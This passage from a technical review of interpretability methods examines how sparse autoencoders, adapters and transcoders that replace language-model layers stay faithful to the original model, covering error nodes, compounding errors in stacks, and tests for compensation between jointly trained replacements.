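The stabilized version's predictions diverge the most from the original model's, about five times as much as the ordinary TopK SAE's, even though its loss gap is close to zero. RouteSAE has the largest loss gap in the table and the lowest divergence. After fine-tuning, ScopeSAE is close to the ordinary TopK SAE on both measures.

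Zeng and colleagues attribute the high divergence to better predictions and don't consider it a defect. That is a fair defense if the goal is a model that predicts text well. But better predictions are as much a departure from the original model as worse ones when we are trying to explain that model, and the same applies to the adapted models' MMLU scores.

A low average KL divergence is better evidence of output faithfulness, but the model can still fail on a particular task. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) compared two kinds of SAE at block 8 of GPT-2 Small, in three pairs with matched training. One kind minimized squared error, and the other also had to preserve what simple linear classifiers could read from the activations. On ordinary web text, the second kind had a KL divergence 1 to 3 percent lower in every pair. But on 2,048 prompts that tested whether the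 model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names, the model's accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the second kind.

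## Repairs when many layers are replaced at once

A single SAE shows what one layer represents, but explaining how a model reaches an answer requires connecting features across layers. Researchers therefore want to use several SAEs at once, and the loss then grows much faster than the number of SAEs. Chen and colleagues' adapters removed most of this extra loss for a stack of seven SAEs. However, experiments with other kinds of sparse replacement suggest that parts trained together can learn to cancel one another's errors, which gives good predictions but a misleading account of what each layer does.

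### Circuits and error nodes

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) introduced a method in which a circuit is a set of causally linked SAE features that together reproduce the model's behavior on a task. For subject–verb agreement, one of the tasks in the paper, a researcher might measure how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" after a plural subject, then set one feature to zero and see how much the preference changes. Features with a large effect belong in the circuit.

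Tracing a feature at layer 20 back to features at layer 10 using the dictionaries alone requires running the model on both SAEs' reconstructions. Otherwise, the layer 20 SAE also receives information that no latent at layer 10 represents. But engineers normally train each SAE on the original model's activations, so with both SAEs in use, the layer 20 SAE receives inputs unlike its training data. It may activate the wrong latents or use some of its limited number of active latents to represent the layer 10 SAE's error.

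A stack of SAEs can fail even if each SAE works well alone, because errors can grow from one SAE to the next. As an invented example, suppose each SAE adds an error of 0.1 and the error already present grows by half before the next SAE. The total is 0.1 after one SAE, 0.475 after three and 3.2 after seven. Without this growth, seven errors could add up to at most 0.7.

Marks and colleagues avoid the problem by adding each SAE's error, ε, back to its reconstruction, which keeps the output exact and stops errors from accumulating. They treat ε as an error node in the circuit and measure its effect on the behavior as they would a feature's. The circuit diagrams in *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) show features as rectangles and errors as triangles, with darker shading for stronger effects. A dark triangle means that the behavior depends on something the dictionary has not captured.

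Engels and colleagues say that current circuit analysis relies on these uninterpreted terms, which can be large and complicate interpretation. They also found that the outputs of earlier SAEs explain part of a later SAE's error, so circuit analysis could trace some of an error node to known latents instead of treating it all as noise.

Error nodes also make the reconstruction exact only on the prompt where the researcher recorded the errors. If someone changes a feature but keeps the recorded ε, the correction no longer matches the changed activation. A repair that lowered the loss without error nodes would produce a model that runs on any text and passes everything through latents at the chosen layers.

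### Adapters around a stack of SAEs

Chen and colleagues tried to build such a model from Llama-3.1-8B and the published Llama Scope SAEs, each of which has 131,072 latents and keeps 50 active. They inserted all the SAEs of a stack at once and trained low-rank adapters on 15 million tokens, with the same KL objective as for a single SAE. They spread the SAEs as far apart as possible, in six configurations:

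- one SAE, at layer 16
- three, at layers 10, 20 and 30
- five, at every sixth layer from 6 to 30
- seven, at every fourth layer from 4 to 28
- ten, at every third layer from 3 to 30
- fifteen, at every second layer from 2 to 30

With three SAEs, the adapters lowered the cross-entropy loss from 3.55 to 2.45 nats. With seven, they lowered it from 7.83 to 2.78, so the typical probability of the correct next token rose from about 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 16. The adapted model with three SAEs had a lower loss than the unadapted model with one.

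Chen and colleagues plot the other configurations but give exact losses before and after training only for these two. With five SAEs and no adapters, they report a loss of almost 10 nats, which is higher than with seven. The damage therefore depends on which layers have SAEs as well as on how many do. Even a unigram model, which predicts each token only from its overall frequency, would have a lower loss than 10 nats. At that level the model has stopped working, and differences in loss mostly reflect how confident it is in its wrong predictions.

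These results are not directly comparable with the 30 to 55 percent of the gap that adapters closed for single SAEs, because the paper does not report the unmodified Llama model's loss on this text. If that loss were 2.0 nats, for example, the adapters would have closed 71 percent of the gap for three SAEs and 87 percent for seven. The share for seven depends little on the assumed loss because the starting gap is so large. That large starting gap also makes the repair look better than it is. Most of the gap closes once a model that no longer works becomes one that works moderately well, but after repair the loss with seven SAEs was still 0.33 nats higher than with three.

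Published descriptions of the latents may no longer apply, as with a single SAE that has adapters before it. In a stack, they may also fail because the SAE at layer 20 receives a stream that has already passed through the SAE at layer 10.

Chen and colleagues call the technique extremely promising for circuit analysis, but they did not look for a circuit in any of these models. Their test of the adapted model without its SAE used Gemma models with a single SAE. So the only evidence for the stacks is the loss, which doesn't show whether each layer still does its original job or the layers together reach similar predictions by other means.

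### Transcoders as replacements for MLP layers

Most of the evidence on that difference comes from transcoders, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda describe in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). A transcoder has the same form as an SAE but predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Ordinary training minimizes the squared error of that prediction plus a sparsity penalty. A transcoder can replace the MLP layer, whereas an SAE placed on the layer's output only reconstructs what the layer has already computed.

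This makes links between features easier to calculate. If an earlier latent has value z and decoder direction d, it adds zd to the residual stream. A later latent with encoder direction e then receives z(e · d) from it along the direct path, apart from the rescaling that normalization layers apply. With SAEs, one latent can usually affect another only through MLPs, whose response depends on everything else in the activation.

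Transcoders also have a harder task than SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues found that transcoders for Gemma 2 raised the model's loss more than SAEs on the MLP outputs did. Errors also compound when transcoders replace many layers. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image model stayed close to its normal performance when transcoders replaced only late layers, but got worse when they replaced every layer for all parts of the image.

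A per-layer transcoder predicts only its own MLP's output. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. All the layers are trained jointly. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used this design to study an 18-layer language model, tracing computation in a "replacement model" where the cross-layer transcoder stands in for the MLPs.

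For a particular prompt, such a model can match the original exactly. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, it reuses the attention patterns and normalization statistics from the original run and adds an error correction, again as an error node, at each layer. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effects of these error nodes, transcoder features and input tokens on features and output scores.

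A simple repair can also improve a replacement model's output without making its internal activations more accurate. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) used the original MLP neurons of Gemma 3 4B instead of learned features, keeping only the most active on each token. At first, this gave a high KL divergence and a squared error larger than the variance of the true outputs. They then trained one linear map on the pruned output, using both squared error and KL divergence as losses. The KL divergence fell below that of transcoders, but the squared error remained substantially higher than theirs.

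Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that the neurons already contain what matters for the predictions, and that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not matter for those predictions. But the KL result alone would also be expected if the map had found another route to the same output. Their better evidence comes from the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how an MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. In late layers, the pruned neurons without the trained map matched the original MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder did.

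### Three replacement protocols

Jointly trained replacements for two layers can give the right output even when each is wrong, because their errors can cancel. For example, if a prediction depends on the sum of two layers' contributions, and the original layers contribute 2 and 3, the replacements might contribute 4 and 1. The sum is still 5, so the output is correct, but the first layer would account for 80 percent of the effect in a circuit instead of 40 percent. Replacing one layer at a time reveals the errors, since the sum is 7 when only the first layer is replaced and 3 when only the second is.

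Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, ran a test of this kind on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile. They trained transcoders for its four MLPs from the start on the KL divergence of the final predictions. The results therefore concern the objective that the repairs share with end-to-end training, and do not measure what happens when a short repair follows ordinary training. They used three protocols, both for training and for testing:

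- In the clean-input protocol, transcoders replace all four MLPs, but each encoder reads the activation that the original model would have at that point.
- In the error-propagating protocol, transcoders also replace all four MLPs, but each encoder reads the stream as the earlier transcoders have left it, including their errors.
- In the single-layer protocol, a transcoder replaces one MLP at a time, and the rest of the model stays as it was.

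A transcoder that copied its MLP perfectly would do equally well under all three. The table gives the increase in cross-entropy loss for per-layer transcoders with an average of 8, 16 or 32 active latents per token.

| Training protocol | Tested under the same protocol (nats) | Tested under a different protocol (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-input | as low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5, error-propagating |
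| Error-propagating | as low as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2, clean-input |
| Single-layer | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99, all four in place |

Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that a transcoder trained in error-propagating mode learns to account for the systematic errors of earlier transcoders as well as its own MLP's computation. They call this a compensatory strategy.

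The second row is the strongest evidence for that conclusion. In the clean-input test, every encoder receives exactly the input the original MLP would, so a transcoder that faithfully copied its MLP should have done better on this test than in training, but these transcoders did far worse.

Unfamiliar inputs may contribute to the loss of about 3 nats in the first row, but they are unlikely to account for it alone. Transcoders trained only on clean inputs have not been trained on one another's errors, and even a good copy of an MLP can fail on unfamiliar inputs. But the transcoders trained one at a time had not been trained on those errors either, and the loss with all four in place was less than 1 nat. Joint training probably let each transcoder depart further from its own MLP, since only the combined result had to be right.

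The third row suggests a safer way to build a stack. Four separate gaps of 0.13 to 0.19 nats would add up to 0.52 to 0.76, and the measured loss was 0.56 to 0.99, so the errors compounded only mildly. This may not hold for models with dozens of layers, and the transcoders trained together still predicted much better under their own protocol.

Bushnaq and colleagues ran these tests partly to evaluate their own method, which splits the model's weight matrices into many simple pieces and identifies the few that each token needs. During training, they remove unneeded pieces in random and deliberately harmful combinations. The method raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 nats under all three protocols. The best transcoders did better in the matched tests, raising the loss by 0.23 nats against 0.42 in one example. The researchers regard this difference as an expected drawback of faithfulness. Because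 compensation can produce a good matched score, that score alone is not enough to choose between replacements.

They also compared dictionaries trained from different random seeds. For each latent, they found the most similar latent in the other run, then averaged the cosine similarities. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 when trained on squared error but only 0.44 when trained on KL divergence. For cross-layer transcoders, the scores were 0.61 and 0.35. The KL-only SAEs of Braun and colleagues were similarly unstable. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this instability matters, since a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and their own method scored only around 0.5.

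### Training on partial replacements

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, made compatibility with the original layers part of the training objective. They studied what changed when further training turned Qwen2.5-Math-7B into the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They call the first the base model and the second the target. In each of the 28 layers, they replaced the target's MLP with the base model's MLP plus a transcoder T:

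MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_target(x)

The transcoder has to represent only the difference between the two MLPs, which is much easier than replacing a whole layer. An average of 0.1 to 10 active latents per layer was enough, whereas full replacements typically use 20 to 200. These adapters are sparse dictionaries, unlike the low-rank adapters of Chen and colleagues.

The training loss includes a sparsity penalty, the KL divergence of the outputs and the squared error of the hidden states, the activations that pass from layer to layer. Hu and colleagues add a bridging loss, which works in two directions:

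1. Run the replacement model up to some layer, pass its hidden state to the target model's remaining layers, and compare the output with the target's.
2. Run the target model up to that layer, pass its hidden state to the replacement's remaining layers, and make the same comparison.

Each of the 28 layers can be either the original or its replacement, which gives 2²⁸, or about 268 million, combinations. The bridging loss covers only those that switch once between original and replacement layers. Running even these at every step would take too much computation, so each training step uses one randomly chosen layer for the switch.

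To test the result, Hu and colleagues replaced only the first k layers, only the final k layers, or a single layer. In every case, the KL divergence was lower than with all layers replaced, and it fell steadily as more of the target's layers were restored. They take this as a sign that each replacement layer approximates its target layer instead of relying on later layers to correct its errors. The tests of the first and final k layers are close to what training optimized, so good results are expected. Replacing one layer in the middle is a more independent test because it requires two switches between target and replacement layers, which the bridging loss does not cover.

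They then trained a version without the bridging loss. The squared error of its hidden states stayed very low, but its KL divergence under partial replacement rose substantially. So training on squared error at every layer, even with the KL loss on the final output, was not enough to make the parts interchangeable with the originals. A small error in a sensitive direction adds little to the squared error, and later replacement layers can adapt to it during training.

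The rise was greatest when transcoders replaced the final k layers. Hu and colleagues read this as confirmation that the bridging loss helps the transcoders' outputs fit in with later computation, but in this test no original layers come after the replaced ones. More likely, the late transcoders had learned to correct errors from the early ones, and kept making those corrections when they received an exact hidden state. The error-propagating transcoders of Bushnaq and colleagues failed in the same situation.

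Hu and colleagues also tested some features in the target model. They traced the model's tendency to write words such as "wait" to about 5,600 of the 229,000 features. Deleting these from the replacement cut the length of its answers by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same features in the target also shortened its answers, with a slight fall in accuracy. The match was imperfect, because suppression at full strength made the target incoherent and they had to use half strength. The result is still direct evidence that features found in a replacement affect the original model, and measuring the loss of a spliced model cannot provide such evidence.

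### What the test would mean for adapted SAEs

Chen and colleagues trained their adapters in a way that allows them to compensate for SAE errors at other layers. All the SAEs were in place at every training step, each one received activations that contained the earlier errors, and the only target was the final prediction. An adapter at layer 25 could have learned to undo a mistake from the SAE at layer 10, or an adapter at layer 8 could have learned to distort the activations so that more information gets through the layer 10 SAE. A circuit traced through the stack would then include steps that the original model never takes.

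This does not show that compensation happened. The SAEs were frozen after ordinary training, which ties each reconstruction to a real activation. Low-rank adapters trained for 15 million tokens also have less freedom than transcoders trained from scratch. With a single SAE, the adapters even brought the later activations slightly closer to the original ones. But a stack of SAEs introduces much larger errors and gives the adapters more places to correct them, so the single-SAE result may not hold for a stack.

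Results from partial replacement should be interpreted slightly differently here, because the adapters keep correcting for an SAE's error even after a researcher removes that SAE. It matters for circuit analysis whether the adapters correct each SAE's error before it reaches the next SAE or leave it for later layers to cancel.

A version of the clean-input test could distinguish these possibilities. For the stack at layers 10, 20 and 30, a researcher would take the original model's activation at layer 10, encode and decode it with the SAE, and run the result through the adapted layers 11 to 20, then through the original model's layers from 21 onward. If the predictions are closer to the original model's than they are with the unadapted layers 11 to 20, the adaptation improves that segment on its own. If they are worse, even though the complete stack predicts well, the segments depend on one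 another. Comparing only hidden states would not be enough, because the squared error stayed low in the version without the bridging loss.

Chen and colleagues do not report a test of this kind for their stacks. They could also make compensation less likely by training with a random subset of the SAEs inserted at each step, so that no particular error is always present. The target would always be the original model's predictions. Sampling one of the 128 subsets of the seven SAEs at each step would add no passes through the model. However, the adapters would probably close less of the gap when all seven SAEs are in place.

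Karvonen's dictionary fine-tune repairs each SAE while the rest of the model is original, much like the single-layer protocol, so SAEs repaired this way could not have learned to rely on one another's errors. A stack of them would probably have a higher loss than a stack with jointly trained adapters, and the difference would roughly show how much of the adapters' gain depends on joint training.
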